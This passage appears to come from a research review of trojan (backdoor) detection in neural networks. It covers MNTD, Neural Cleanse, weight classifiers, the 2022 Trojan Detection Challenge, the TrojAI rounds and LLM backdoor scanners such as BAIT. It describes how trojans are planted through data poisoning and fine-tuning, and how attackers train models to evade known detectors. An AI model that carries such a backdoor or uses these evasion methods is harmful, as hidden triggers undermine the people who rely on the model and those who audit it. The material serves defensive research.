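On digit classifiers with patch triggers, MNTD had an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 92.4% for Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 92% and 54%. MNTD also detected some trojans unlike those in its shadow models. When the trigger made a classifier read each digit as the next one up, MNTD scored almost 100%. Neural Cleanse scored only 51%, because it looks for a label that a small change to the input can produce from every other class, and this trojan created no such label. On classifiers that tell dogs from cats, MNTD scored between 81% and 90% when the suspect model had an architecture that none of the shadow models shared.

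MNTD took about 14 hours to prepare for the digit classifiers. It then needed less than three milliseconds per model, while Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds. MNTD therefore saves time only if the defender has more than about 860 models of the same kind to check. Xu and colleagues found that 256 shadow models already gave good results, and using that few would lower that number considerably.

They also tried training the meta-classifier on clean models alone. This version had an AUROC of 99.98% on one task but did no better than chance on others. They left the reason for future work.

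An attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier can defeat MNTD by adding its suspicion score to the training loss, so that the network learns the trojan and also learns to keep that score low. Xu and colleagues report that models trained this way always evaded the detector, with almost no drop in accuracy or attack success rate. To counter this, they gave the meta-classifier random parameters and tuned only the queries, so that an attacker could not know the exact test in advance. The AUROC against informed attackers then ranged from 76% to 97%, depending on the task.

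### Weight analysis

A meta-network can also take a model's parameters as its input, so the defender doesn't have to run the model. In the simplest version, the input is a set of statistics for each layer. Reese and colleagues list the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the weights, along with histograms and measures of the weight matrix's structure.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, use the weights more directly. They treat each model's full list of weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and ask whether a flat surface in this space can separate clean models from trojaned ones.

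For the models that a detector trains on, the answer is almost always yes, but this proves very little. A list often has tens or hundreds of millions of entries, while the labelled collection has a few hundred models at most, so a surface that happens to separate them is easy to find. What matters is whether it also separates new models. Most of the method therefore consists of reducing the list to weights that are likely to be informative and making them comparable between models with the same architecture:

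- **Reference-model subtraction.** In most TrojAI rounds, models with the same architecture started as copies of one public model. Huster and colleagues subtract the public model's weights, which leaves the changes that later training made. Subtracting the same numbers from every model cannot make the two groups more separable in principle, but it made the classifier more robust in practice.
- **Normalisation.** A tensor is a block of weights, such as the weight matrix of one layer. They divide each tensor by its standard deviation, so that differences in overall scale matter less.
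- **Choice of tensors.** They train a separate classifier on each tensor, test it on models held back from training, and keep the 25 tensors with the best average AUROC. Without this step, a tensor with 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative one with 64.
- **Choice of weights.** Within these tensors, they measure how well each weight separates the two groups by itself and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 50%. For example, a weight that is larger in the trojaned model in 90% of pairs is as useful as one that is smaller in 90% of pairs.

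The last step is logistic regression, which multiplies each selected weight *zₖ* by a learned coefficient *wₖ*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p*(trojaned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Σₖ *wₖzₖ* + *b*)), where *k* runs from 1 to 1,000

This works only if the same position in the list means roughly the same thing in every model. It often does not, because the hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units along with all their connections rearranges the weights without changing the function the network computes. Networks trained from different random starting weights can therefore end up with similar units in different positions.

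Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest. If one model has the weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and another has (0.9, 0.2, −0.5), both become (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9). The 500th entry in a sorted tensor is always its 500th-smallest weight, whichever units it connects. The sorted list is a detailed summary of how the weights are distributed, so this version of the method resembles the per-layer statistics used to win the 2022 detection track. Sorting also makes the classifier harder to interpret, because the 500th-smallest weight is a different connection in each model.

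Other solutions to the ordering problem are more elaborate. Reese and colleagues describe classifiers from the research institute SRI International whose output stays the same when the units are reordered. In a TrojAI round on malware detectors, a version that learned from the raw weights had an AUROC of 80%, compared with 67% for one that used histograms, but the raw-weight version needed too much memory for larger networks. Huster and colleagues tried several alternatives to sorting, and none was reliably better.

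### Results and failures of the linear classifier

The labels for the 2022 challenge's test networks were not public, so Huster and colleagues used the 1,000 labelled training networks and repeatedly held back a tenth of them for testing. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with the contestants'. Sorting raised the AUROC from 54% to 87% for the MNIST digit classifiers, from 44% to 90% for the road-sign classifiers and from 71% to 100% for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the AUROC was 100% with or without sorting.

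For the TrojAI rounds, the organisers' server tested the submitted classifier on hidden models. The table gives the AUROC of the classifier's standard version, which does not sort the weights, and of the best competing entry.

| TrojAI round | Task of the models | Linear classifier | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 96% | 96% |
| 11 | Image classification | 99% | 96% |
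| 13 | Object detection | 52% | 93% |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | Question answering | 97% | 99% |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 89% | 100% |

These are strong results for such a simple method, especially since the competitors generally adapted their detectors to each round and Huster and colleagues did not.

Sorting did not help here, and in round 15 it reduced the AUROC from 97% to 81%. Huster and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned from a common ancestor already keep similar units in similar places, so sorting discards useful information. That is plausible for the image and language models. But Huster and colleagues also say that TrojAI's reinforcement-learning models started from random weights, and the unsorted classifier did well on those too, so random starting weights cannot be the whole reason the 2022 networks needed sorting.

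The classifier failed completely in round 13, where the training and test models had different distributions and different triggers. Only one entry had an AUROC above 80% in that round, and it used a form of trigger inversion.

A detector trained on one trigger can sometimes detect another. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small classifiers of clothing images, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a watermark. When they trained the sorted version of the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other, its AUROC was between 83% and 100%. However, they had made all the models themselves in much the same way, and a new trigger may affect the detector less than a new way of training models would.

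It also generally needs about 50 labelled models per architecture. In round 9, a set of language tasks, it had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added models from the published test set, the average AUROC was still only 77%.

On the hardest task in that round, the detector did better on the less complex models. This fits an existing conjecture that a network with spare capacity can hold a trojan with little visible disturbance. Weight analysis also becomes less effective as models grow. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers avoid making models much larger than their task requires, so that tampering is easier to see. This might be practical for a road-sign classifier, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has no single task to determine its size.

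### A signal without an explanation

Huster and colleagues found that average weight size did not distinguish trojaned models from clean ones in a group of image classifiers from round 11. Trojaned models might be expected to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. To check this, they computed the Frobenius norm of each weight tensor, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and averaged the norms across each model. The averages for clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that classifying models by them was 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

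They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the separate norm of each tensor. It was 64% accurate on new models. The norms therefore contain information about trojans, although the simple theory about them is wrong.

If trojaned models tended to have slightly larger weights in one layer and slightly smaller ones in another, the average would stay the same, but a detector could still identify them from the combination. This does not explain why a trojan would affect the weights this way, and Huster and colleagues say they lack "a strong justification for why these particular features should be effective".

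In a contest, the lack of an explanation may not matter much. The organisers usually produce the test and training models in the same way, so a classifier that works on one set will probably work on the other. A defender cannot count on this, because the attacker decides how to train the trojaned model. A defender who doesn't know what the classifier responds to can't tell which attacks it would still detect.

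In round 13, the linear classifier's cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.14, worse than the 0.69 that a detector would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of being trojaned. The classifier was therefore often confident when it was wrong, and a user could not have told from its output that these models were different from those in round 11.

Neural Cleanse also fails in many situations, but users can predict some of them because the method is based on an explicit assumption about shortcuts. For example, they can expect it to be unreliable for large triggers and for trojans with several target labels. Users can also check a positive result by adding the recovered pattern to new images and seeing whether the label changes. A high score from the weight classifier comes with no pattern to test, so users would need another method to confirm it.

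An attacker with a copy of the weight classifier could presumably train a model to evade it, as Xu and colleagues did with MNTD, because logistic regression is also differentiable. But hiding a trojan from every possible classifier may be difficult. Mazeika and colleagues found that trojans designed to evade existing detectors left traces in the parameters that new detectors could detect.

Reese and colleagues also list the lack of clear explanations as a limitation of weight analysis. They suggest that future research could connect suspicious weights to the model's decisions or to the training data that produced them. That would be interpretability research, and it could show whether a classifier has found the trojan itself or only a by-product of how the model was made.

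Until then, weight analysis is probably most useful for screening. A company that fine-tunes many small models from the same base could train a few dozen clean and trojaned versions, fit a classifier to their weights, and use it to decide which other models to examine more closely. A clean result would be weaker evidence than a suspicious one, because the company can test the classifier only on the kinds of trojan it thought to plant.

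## The 2022 NeurIPS Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2022 challenge tested detectors on trojans that the organisers had designed to be hard to find. By then, published detectors often had an AUROC above 90% on standard trojans, but theoretical work suggested that an attacker could make trojans much harder to detect. Mazeika, Hendrycks and the other organisers wanted to know whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

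The organizers also expected interpretability to play a part, writing on the Trojan Detection Challenge website that anyone who wanted to understand trojan detection thoroughly would probably need to know something about what happens inside a network. As far as their published accounts show, the teams that later won the detection track and the final round got almost perfect scores without any such knowledge.

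The contest ran from July to early November 2022, with a prize pool of $50,000 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to Mazeika and colleagues, 193 teams joined and 70 of them made submissions.

### Tracks and networks

The competition had five tracks in two rounds. In the primary round, teams could try to detect trojaned networks, predict a trojan's target label, locate its trigger, or build trojans that evade detection. In the final round's only track, teams tried to detect trojans built with one of the best methods from the evasion track.

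For the detection track, the organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them with trojans, and divided them equally into training, validation and test sets. The classifiers were split evenly among four image collections: MNIST (digits), GTSRB (German road signs), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs). The training set therefore gave each team 250 labelled networks per collection, 125 of them with trojans. The MNIST classifiers were five-layer convolutional networks, while the others used larger and quite different designs, so a detector that worked on one group could easily fail on another.

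Half the trojans used a patch of random black and white pixels as their trigger, with a different size and position for each network. The other half used a random pattern blended over the whole image. The organisers made both kinds harder to detect than usual by fine-tuning clean networks instead of training trojaned ones from scratch, and by training each network to behave normally when an image contained a trigger other than its own.

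The target-label and trigger-location tracks each had 2,000 networks, all with trojans. The location track used only patch triggers, since a pattern that covers the whole image has no location to find.

Teams could not train extra networks from scratch, but the rules let them look for patterns across the unlabelled test networks. For example, a team could treat its most confident predictions as additional labels and retrain its detector. A defender with only one suspicious model would gain little from this.

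A day or two after the contest opened, a participant found a loophole in the validation networks. Mantas Mazeika, one of the organisers, announced a new rule against such shortcuts in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (mmazeika, 2022). Among other features, the rule banned the use of a counter, stored in some networks, that recorded how many batches of data the network had processed during training. If trojaned networks have had more training than clean ones, participants could use this counter to identify them without learning anything about trojans. The organisers replaced the validation set and deleted the old scores.

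### The results

The winners beat the best baseline by a wide margin in every track. The table shows the leading teams' results on the test networks for the four tracks in which they analysed trojans.

| Track | Measure | Leading teams | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | Exness 99.98%, QCRI 99.96%, HRI 99.5% | Neural Cleanse 73.7% |
| Target label | Accuracy | HRI 98.6%, PurdueRutgers 96.2%, Exness 95.5% | Neural Cleanse 55.7% |
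| Trigger location | IoU | HRI 28.4%, PurdueRutgers 28.1%, Exness 11.1% | Neural Cleanse 6.6% |
| Final round (detection) | AUROC | Di Tang 100%, IUB 100%, Exness 99.7% | Neural Cleanse 60.3% |

The detection test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. Exness's AUROC of 99.98% means it put only about 50 of these pairs in the wrong order. The target-label scores are almost as impressive, since random guessing would be right only about 6% of the time. CIFAR-100 has 100 labels, and the road signs have 43.

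Locating the trigger was much harder. A predicted patch of exactly the right size and shape, but shifted sideways by a little more than half its width, would have an IoU of about 28%. The winning score is an average, so it could also come from a mixture of good predictions and complete misses. Mazeika and colleagues report that HRI's predictions overlapped the real trigger most of the time.

Weak baselines may have inflated the winners' margins. The organisers deliberately chose trojans on which these detectors did much worse than usual. They also wrote their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the contest's networks. As of late October, according to mmazeika's *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), they had not yet asked the original developers to check either version. Scanners of this kind benefit from careful tuning, so 73.7% is probably a low estimate of what trigger inversion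 could have achieved in the detection track.

### What the winning teams did

The team from Exness, an online trading company, was three employees who worked on fraud, business data and language processing. Their detector fed summary statistics of each layer's parameters to simple regression models.

Summary statistics greatly shorten the description of a network. If a team computed ten statistics for each layer of a five-layer digit classifier, it would have only 50 numbers per network, and 250 labelled examples might well be enough to learn from. Mazeika and colleagues say the approach did well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. They do not mention the road-sign networks, for which Exness may have needed something else.

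In Exness's interview *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), team member Pavel Pleskov, who had spent three years entering machine-learning contests, says the team came up with hypotheses, tested them separately and combined whatever helped. Competitors caught up twice, and each time the team regained the lead with a new approach. Pleskov describes no attempt to work out what a trojan does inside a network. The work seems to have been much like any other data-science contest, except that the objects to classify were neural networks.

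IUB, one of the two winners of the final round, treated each network's parameters as a sequence and applied a deep time-series classifier directly to them. Such a classifier learns which patterns in a sequence distinguish one group from another, and is normally used for measurements taken over time, such as a heart recording. The final round contained only digit classifiers, which are small enough to make this practical.

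The leading teams in the other tracks relied more on trigger inversion. PurdueRutgers combined two existing scanners to predict target labels and locate triggers, and HRI and Exness also used trigger inversion as part of their approach. Trigger inversion suits these tasks because a successful search produces both a label and a candidate trigger. The target-label task was also partly simpler than detection because the teams knew that every network had a trojan, so they only had to pick the most suspicious label, without deciding whether it was suspicious enough.

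Most winning submissions used different methods for different image datasets and network architectures. Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether a single method could do as well. This matters for using the winning detectors elsewhere, because adapting a method to four known groups of networks is easier than detecting trojans in any kind of model a defender may receive.

It is also unclear what the parameter-based detectors responded to. The organisers made the trojaned networks by fine-tuning clean ones, and this extra training may have changed the weights in ways unrelated to the trigger. A detector could get a perfect score by recognising those changes. The rules banned training counters, the most obvious sign of extra training, but allowed any feature derived from the trained parameters, which could contain subtler signs of it.

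One way to check would be to fine-tune some clean networks for just as long without planting a trojan, and see whether the detectors flagged them. Mazeika and colleagues do not report this test. They suggest that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, which they call good news for defenders. This is plausible, but it would be much less encouraging if the mark came from the organisers' method of inserting the trojan rather than from the trojan itself.

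### Trojans built to evade the baselines

In the evasion track, teams tried to make trojaned digit classifiers that the baseline detectors could not recognise. The best of these detectors had an AUROC of 94.1% on ordinary trojans. On the networks from the three leading teams, the figure was between 49.3% and 54.2%, which is about chance.

The scoring made these networks look somewhat more evasive than they were. Teams gained by pushing the AUROC of two fixed-rule detectors below 50%, although a defender could have reversed those detectors' scores and done better than chance. The scoring does not explain MNTD's failure, because the organisers trained it on the submitted networks themselves and it still could not distinguish them from clean ones.

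For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them with trojans planted by the method of one of these three teams. They provided no labelled examples and asked teams to use their primary-round detectors unmodified (Trojan Detection Challenge, *Tracks*). They wanted to see how well the detectors worked on trojans planted in a way they had not been trained on (mmazeika, *Final Round Dataset*, 2022). Neural Cleanse scored 60.3%, while MNTD and ABS did no better than chance. Two teams separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly.

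The organisers concluded that a trojan may evade every existing detector and still be easy for a new one to find. The final round is the best evidence that the winning detectors had learned more than the quirks of one training procedure, because it used a different method of planting trojans. However, the new networks still classified digits, and their triggers and target labels came from the same distribution as before. The two planting methods may also have left similar by-products in the weights.

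Teams in the evasion track knew which baselines they had to defeat, but they could not respond to the detectors that won the final round. Xu and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who knows a detector can train a network to fool it. Another round might have shown whether attackers could also fool the new detectors this way.

### Undetectable trojans in theory

The organisers had worried about the theoretical result that Filan later raised with Casper. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a trojan to any classifier so that no efficient test limited to queries can find an input on which the trojaned classifier differs from the original. They also proved that, for two ways of training simple networks, no efficient test can tell a trojaned network from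 a clean one, even with access to its weights and training data, if certain problems about lattices and hidden patterns in random graphs are as hard as researchers believe.

The perfect scores in the challenge are consistent with both proofs. One proof applies only to tests that query a network without seeing its weights, and every team had the weights. The other shows that trojans can be undetectable even with access to the weights, but it covers only two specific training methods, and the organisers used neither.

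The contest's trojans were variants of *BadNets* and of a similar attack that blends the trigger into the image. Both attacks poison the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that someone with full access to the network could probably detect trojans planted this way.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker plants a working trojan only by labelling training examples according to a secret rule for which inputs trigger it, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn that rule. The trojan works only if the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples, so the defender can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the trojan this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no case in which a trojan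 worked but the defender could not recover the rule.

This suggests that the cryptographic worst case is less relevant to trojans planted through labels alone than to those planted by someone who controls the whole training process. It doesn't explain the perfect detection scores, because Kaneko's defender has examples of triggered inputs and the contestants had none.

Interpretability methods are equally limited in the worst case. If a method could reliably locate the trojan in one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable networks, it could also tell that network from a clean one, which no efficient method can do if their assumptions hold. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either interpretability or statistical methods.

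### Whether an interpretability method took part

There is no sign that anyone entered a mechanistic interpretability method. Mazeika and colleagues describe trigger inversion, meta-networks and combinations of the two. The workshop programme, given in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Competition Workshop*, had no session on interpretability. It had invited talks by Shiqing Ma, who helped develop ABS, and Emily Wenger, whose work on triggers made from everyday objects Casper cites. The other talks about methods came from the first-place teams (NeurIPS, *Descriptions of winning methods*, 2022).

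These accounts mostly concern the winners, who had to share their code to receive a prize. The other teams did not have to disclose their methods, so one of the 70 may have tried an interpretability method and finished too low to be noticed. Even that would only show that this particular attempt had failed. Without a record of such an attempt, the challenge shows how well the simpler methods did, but not how an interpretability method would have compared.

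ABS is the nearest thing to a documented entry, with an AUROC of 62.9% in the detection track and 49.0% in the final round. The organisers had chosen trojans that were hard for ABS and had adapted the software themselves. With that caveat, the scores could be seen as a bad loss for interpretability if ABS counts as an interpretability method.

Interpretability researchers also had fewer tools in 2022. They did not widely use sparse autoencoders on language models until 2023, and mechanistic work usually meant a long study of one behaviour in one model. When Casper set his two puzzles in 2023, he argued that a solution would be one of the first clear cases of mechanistic interpretability solving a problem that nobody had chosen to suit it. A trojan contest would have been such a problem in 2022.

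The format would have made it difficult to enter with the mechanistic interpretability methods of the time. Teams had about a week to submit predictions for the 1,000 test networks. A researcher who spent an hour on each would have needed 1,000 hours, so any competitive method had to run automatically. This is a fair criticism of mechanistic interpretability as a way to screen many models, because a company with a thousand models to check would face the same problem. It is weaker evidence about whether a person could find the trojan in a single network given enough time.

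The absence of reverse engineering may suggest that it offered no easy route to the prize, since every team had the weights of small networks for several months and could win $10,000 in the detection track. But few people worked on mechanistic interpretability at the time, and many of them may never have considered entering.

### Detection without location

The same teams entered several tracks, so their results show how much they could learn about a trojan beyond its presence. Exness ranked trojaned networks above clean ones almost perfectly, but its average IoU for trigger location was only 11.1%. HRI named the right target label 98.6% of the time, but its average IoU for location was only 28.4%. The tracks used different networks but the same image collections, and the organisers made the trojans in much the same way.

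The location scores may understate how well a search worked, because a trojan can respond to patterns other than the one its maker intended, and a search that finds one of these gets no credit. Mazeika and colleagues think this was a smaller problem than usual because they had trained the networks to behave normally on incorrect triggers. They consider the location task well defined and think much higher scores are possible.

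The low location scores matter mainly to people who have to keep a trojaned model and want to block its trigger. Even a predicted mask with a perfect IoU would not show them the pattern inside the patch.

An interpretability method might have done better on this task. If researchers could find the neurons that respond to a patch, they could trace the connections back to the part of the image that activates those neurons. This seems feasible in a five-layer digit classifier, but the challenge provides no evidence either way because the leading teams in the location track all used trigger inversion.

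The prizes gave teams little reason to interpret the networks. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* lists a first prize for detection twice as large as the one for trigger location, and no prize for explaining how any network worked. A $500 award for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks gave teams a small incentive to depend less on labelled models. The summary statistics and the time-series classifier both needed labelled examples, whereas trigger inversion can examine a network without them.

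## The TrojAI program and detection with few or no example models

The winning detectors in the 2022 challenge learned from a labelled collection of models, so their near-perfect scores are a poor guide to how well someone with a single downloaded model would do. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe in its final report, is more informative because its organisers deliberately gave teams fewer labelled examples over time. They ran contests from 2020 to 2024 on many kinds of model.

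### Hidden test models and shrinking collections

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid several university and company teams to build detectors, and outsiders could also enter. The US standards institute NIST ran the tests. The first rounds used image classifiers and fairly simple trojans. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* describes a typical one, in which an attacker adds a few stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs.

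Later rounds covered object detection, language tasks such as question answering, reinforcement learning, malware detection and, from 2024, large language models. In one reinforcement-learning round, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava. An agent with the trojan walked into the lava if it saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross. Altogether the organisers made 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from networks with only a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

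In a typical round, NIST gave teams a labelled training set and kept a test set and usually a holdout set private. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages. NIST ran these offline on the test models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit again roughly every 12 hours.

These rules made mechanistic interpretability harder to use than in the 2022 challenge, where teams could inspect the test networks. TrojAI's organisers wanted automated tools, and they hid the test models partly to prevent people from solving the problem by hand. Researchers could study the training models for as long as they liked, but they had to turn what they learned into software that ran unattended.

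The first round's training set had 1,000 models, and a language round in March 2021 had 1,656. By August 2023 a question-answering round had 120, and the first round on large language models, in April 2024, had 12. A round on removing trojans from language models had the smallest set, with one clean model and one trojaned model.

### Weight analysis and the need for similar models

The table compares the AUROC scores of two approaches over the later rounds. The weight-statistics scores are from a team at the International Computer Science Institute, which trained classifiers on summary statistics of each model's weights. The last column gives the best score Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion and related methods, with a dash where they list none.

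| Round | Models | Labelled examples | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion and related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | PDF malware detectors | 120 | 99% | – |
| 13 | Object detectors | 121 | 75% | 93% |
| 14 | Reinforcement-learning agents | 238 | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 95% | – |
| 16 | Reinforcement-learning agents | 222 | 95% | 100% |
| 17 | Android malware detectors | 120 | 99% | 99% |
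| 18 | Network-traffic classifiers | 48 | 72% | 71% |
| 19 | Large language models | 12 | – | 100% |

Weight analysis is fast. The classifier took about ten minutes to check all the models in round 12. It was also very accurate on small models, such as the malware detectors, when it had enough example models.

The number of examples doesn't explain the results by itself, though. About 120 labelled models were enough for 99% on PDF malware detectors but only 75% on object detectors. Round 10, an earlier object-detection round, had only slightly more examples (144), yet the linear weight classifier of Huster and colleagues matched the best trigger-inversion method there. The classifier later failed in round 13.

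The team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts that did best in round 13 says that round 10 favoured detectors trained on example models because all its models came from one dataset and two architectures. Round 13 mixed several datasets and architectures. A weight classifier therefore needs a collection of models that closely resemble the suspect. Someone with one downloaded model might find a few hundred others on the internet, but they would have trouble finding a few hundred that had been trained in the same way as theirs, with and without trojans.

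Weight analysis also gets less accurate as models grow. The International Computer Science Institute team found this even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. A large network has more spare capacity to hide a trojan. It also has more weights to summarise, so a classifier needs more examples to learn which statistics matter, and large example models take a lot of compute to train. The team's results don't separate these explanations, and the team cautions that different architectures are hard to compare.

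### Trigger inversion without a collection

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's contests, especially as models grew. The best scores were 91% to 93% in the four image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, and 92% to 95% in the language rounds of 2021 and early 2022.

In principle the method needs only the suspect model and some clean inputs, but several of TrojAI's versions also used labelled models. TopoTrigger, a scanner for image classifiers, searches for several different compact patches that change the model's answer. It then describes each patch by features such as shape and colour, and passes these to a neural network trained on clean and trojaned models. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. The method that got perfect scores on reinforcement-learning agents in the table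 also relied on a classifier trained on labelled agents. It measured how sensitive an agent's choices were to each part of what it saw, and did not explicitly search for a trigger.

Searching is slow when there are many possible combinations of source, target and position. In round 10, adapted versions of existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours per object detector, although the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, the Purdue and Massachusetts team's scanner, starts by trying to change every box the detector draws around a possible object. After a few steps, it continues only with the boxes moving towards the target label. This cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

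For large language models, the same team built BAIT, which searches for the target output instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer any triggered prompt with "Michael! He is the best!" After repeated training on this sentence, the model tends to complete it once "Michael" appears in its answer, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary as the start of an answer to a set of ordinary prompts. If a token leads to the same continuation with high probability across the prompts, BAIT flags the model.

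BAIT averaged 98% on a set of language models that included the team's own, while five adapted trigger-search methods averaged 61%. It scored 100% in both versions of TrojAI's round 19, the second time without any adjustment. It does not need labelled models to train on, although someone still has to choose the threshold for flagging a model. It also does not need the weights, and the team tested it on three closed models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's online service. One of the most successful detectors in a round with only 12 labelled examples was therefore a black-box method, which supports the critics of interpretability much more than its defenders.

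However, the trojans in that round were unusually easy to expose. The organisers had trained the models to respond to each trigger phrase with a fixed phrase, and found that the models had memorised the triggers too. A model given "mercury" would complete the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The organisers later made trojans that changed the meaning of an answer instead, for example by adding an advertisement worded differently each time. These trojans would probably be harder for BAIT to find, because its search relies on a fixed target text.

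### Detectors that fit one round

Rounds 2, 3 and 4 all used image classifiers, and the program's test team ran the detectors from each round on the models from the other two. One team's round 3 detectors did well on that round and poorly on the others. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's detectors transferred better to other rounds each time, and some of its round 4 detectors also worked well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. These three rounds set the same task and were at most a year apart, but moving from images to language took substantial new work.

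Some entries also overfit to the training models. Early round 4 entries from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers scored very well on the training set but badly on the hidden models, and a later version improved on the hidden models while doing worse on the training set. The test team found no sign that teams had learned the test set through repeated submissions, since they did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set. The organisers had drawn the same conclusion in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), after several teams passed the holdout test.

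The holdout models came from the same round, so testing on them could not show whether a detector would work on models that someone else had made. NIST warns on the leaderboard that the results do not indicate the general quality of a detector. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well despite changes of architecture and source dataset but were extremely sensitive to how the organisers had trained the models, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An attacker training their own model has no reason to use the same settings as the organisers.

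A detector's own settings can cause just as much trouble. The test team took an object-detection entry with an AUROC of 98.7% and retrained it with many different learning rates. Some of its answers changed from right to wrong, and the learning rates that caused this overlapped considerably with those that didn't. A contestant can choose a good value by watching the leaderboard, but a company that retrains the detector on its own models has no hidden test set for comparing values.

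### Making a comparison from the suspect itself

A defender who has no similar models can make some from the suspect model by distillation, which means training a new "student" network to reproduce the outputs of an existing "teacher". The defender trains several students from the suspect and compares the L1 norms of their weights (the sums of the weights' absolute values) with those of the suspect. If the suspect has a trojan, a statistical test shows a discrepancy. Reese and colleagues name this as one of the programme's most successful low-data methods, though their concluding chapter gives no scores for it.

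The method presumably works because the students learn from inputs that contain no trigger, so they copy the ordinary behaviour but are unlikely to copy the trojan. Huster and colleagues likewise found that the norms of a model's weights can help detect trojans, although trojaned models did not simply have larger norms. Norms also vary for many harmless reasons, and students of the same teacher give the defender a better idea of what norms to expect for that particular model. The drawback is that the defender must train several students for each suspect model, which takes little compute for a digit classifier but a very large amount for a modern language model.

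*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) presents a cheaper test that needs only the last layer of a classifier. This layer has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger sends every image to one label, that label has to accept a much wider range of features than the others, and its row tends to accumulate positive weights. The defender adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which checks whether the largest of a few numbers is an outlier:

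*Q* = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose the row sums for a digit classifier are 3.1, 2.8, 3.3, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 2.7, 3.1, 6.1 and 2.9. The gap between the two largest sums is 6.1 − 3.3 = 2.8 and the range is 6.1 − 2.7 = 3.4, so *Q* is 0.82. For ten numbers, a *Q* above about 0.47 indicates an outlier at the 95% confidence level, so the defender would suspect the label with the sum of 6.1.

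The test found every trojan on commonly used datasets and was right 98% of the time on a more varied set of over 650 models. However, its reasoning applies to trojans that work on every class, and many of TrojAI's triggers affected only one source class, so the network had to assign fewer kinds of input to the target label. The normal variation between rows also differs by architecture, and Reese and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold with a large set of clean and trojaned networks, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

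Researchers are still working on the problem. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) observes that the main types of detector need either data or a gradient-based search. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes that the defender has no clean or trojaned examples and can only query the final part of the network and see its scores.

Other methods need slightly more information. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) requires a few clean images and the number of objects of each class in the training data, but not the model's weights. The paper justifies requiring the counts partly by noting that TrojAI supplied such statistics. Some public models also come with them, but an attacker who publishes a model could falsify them.

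*BackFlush* (2026) needs one clean language model to compare with the suspect. It rests on the observation that a model with one trojan learns another more quickly. The defender invents a new trigger and target, measures how badly each model predicts the target, and flags the suspect if

loss(clean model) − loss(suspect) > *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold. One comparison model is far easier to find than several hundred, especially if the suspect is a modified copy of a well-known public model. But the suspect's loss could also be lower because someone had fine-tuned it on similar text for an innocent reason, and the defender would need other clean fine-tuned models to know how large a difference to expect.

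### Less reliable trojans

Contest organisers usually want trojans that work nearly every time, because otherwise it is unclear whether a model counts as trojaned. An attacker may not need such reliability, since a trigger that works one time in three can still do plenty of damage if thousands of people use the model.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested TrojAI's detectors on models that the organisers had rejected because their trojans were too unreliable. Compared with the official round, the median fall in AUROC on question-answering models was less than 5 percentage points across all submissions. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, out of 1, at giving the attacker's answer to triggered questions, whereas the official round had required trojaned models to score above 0.75.

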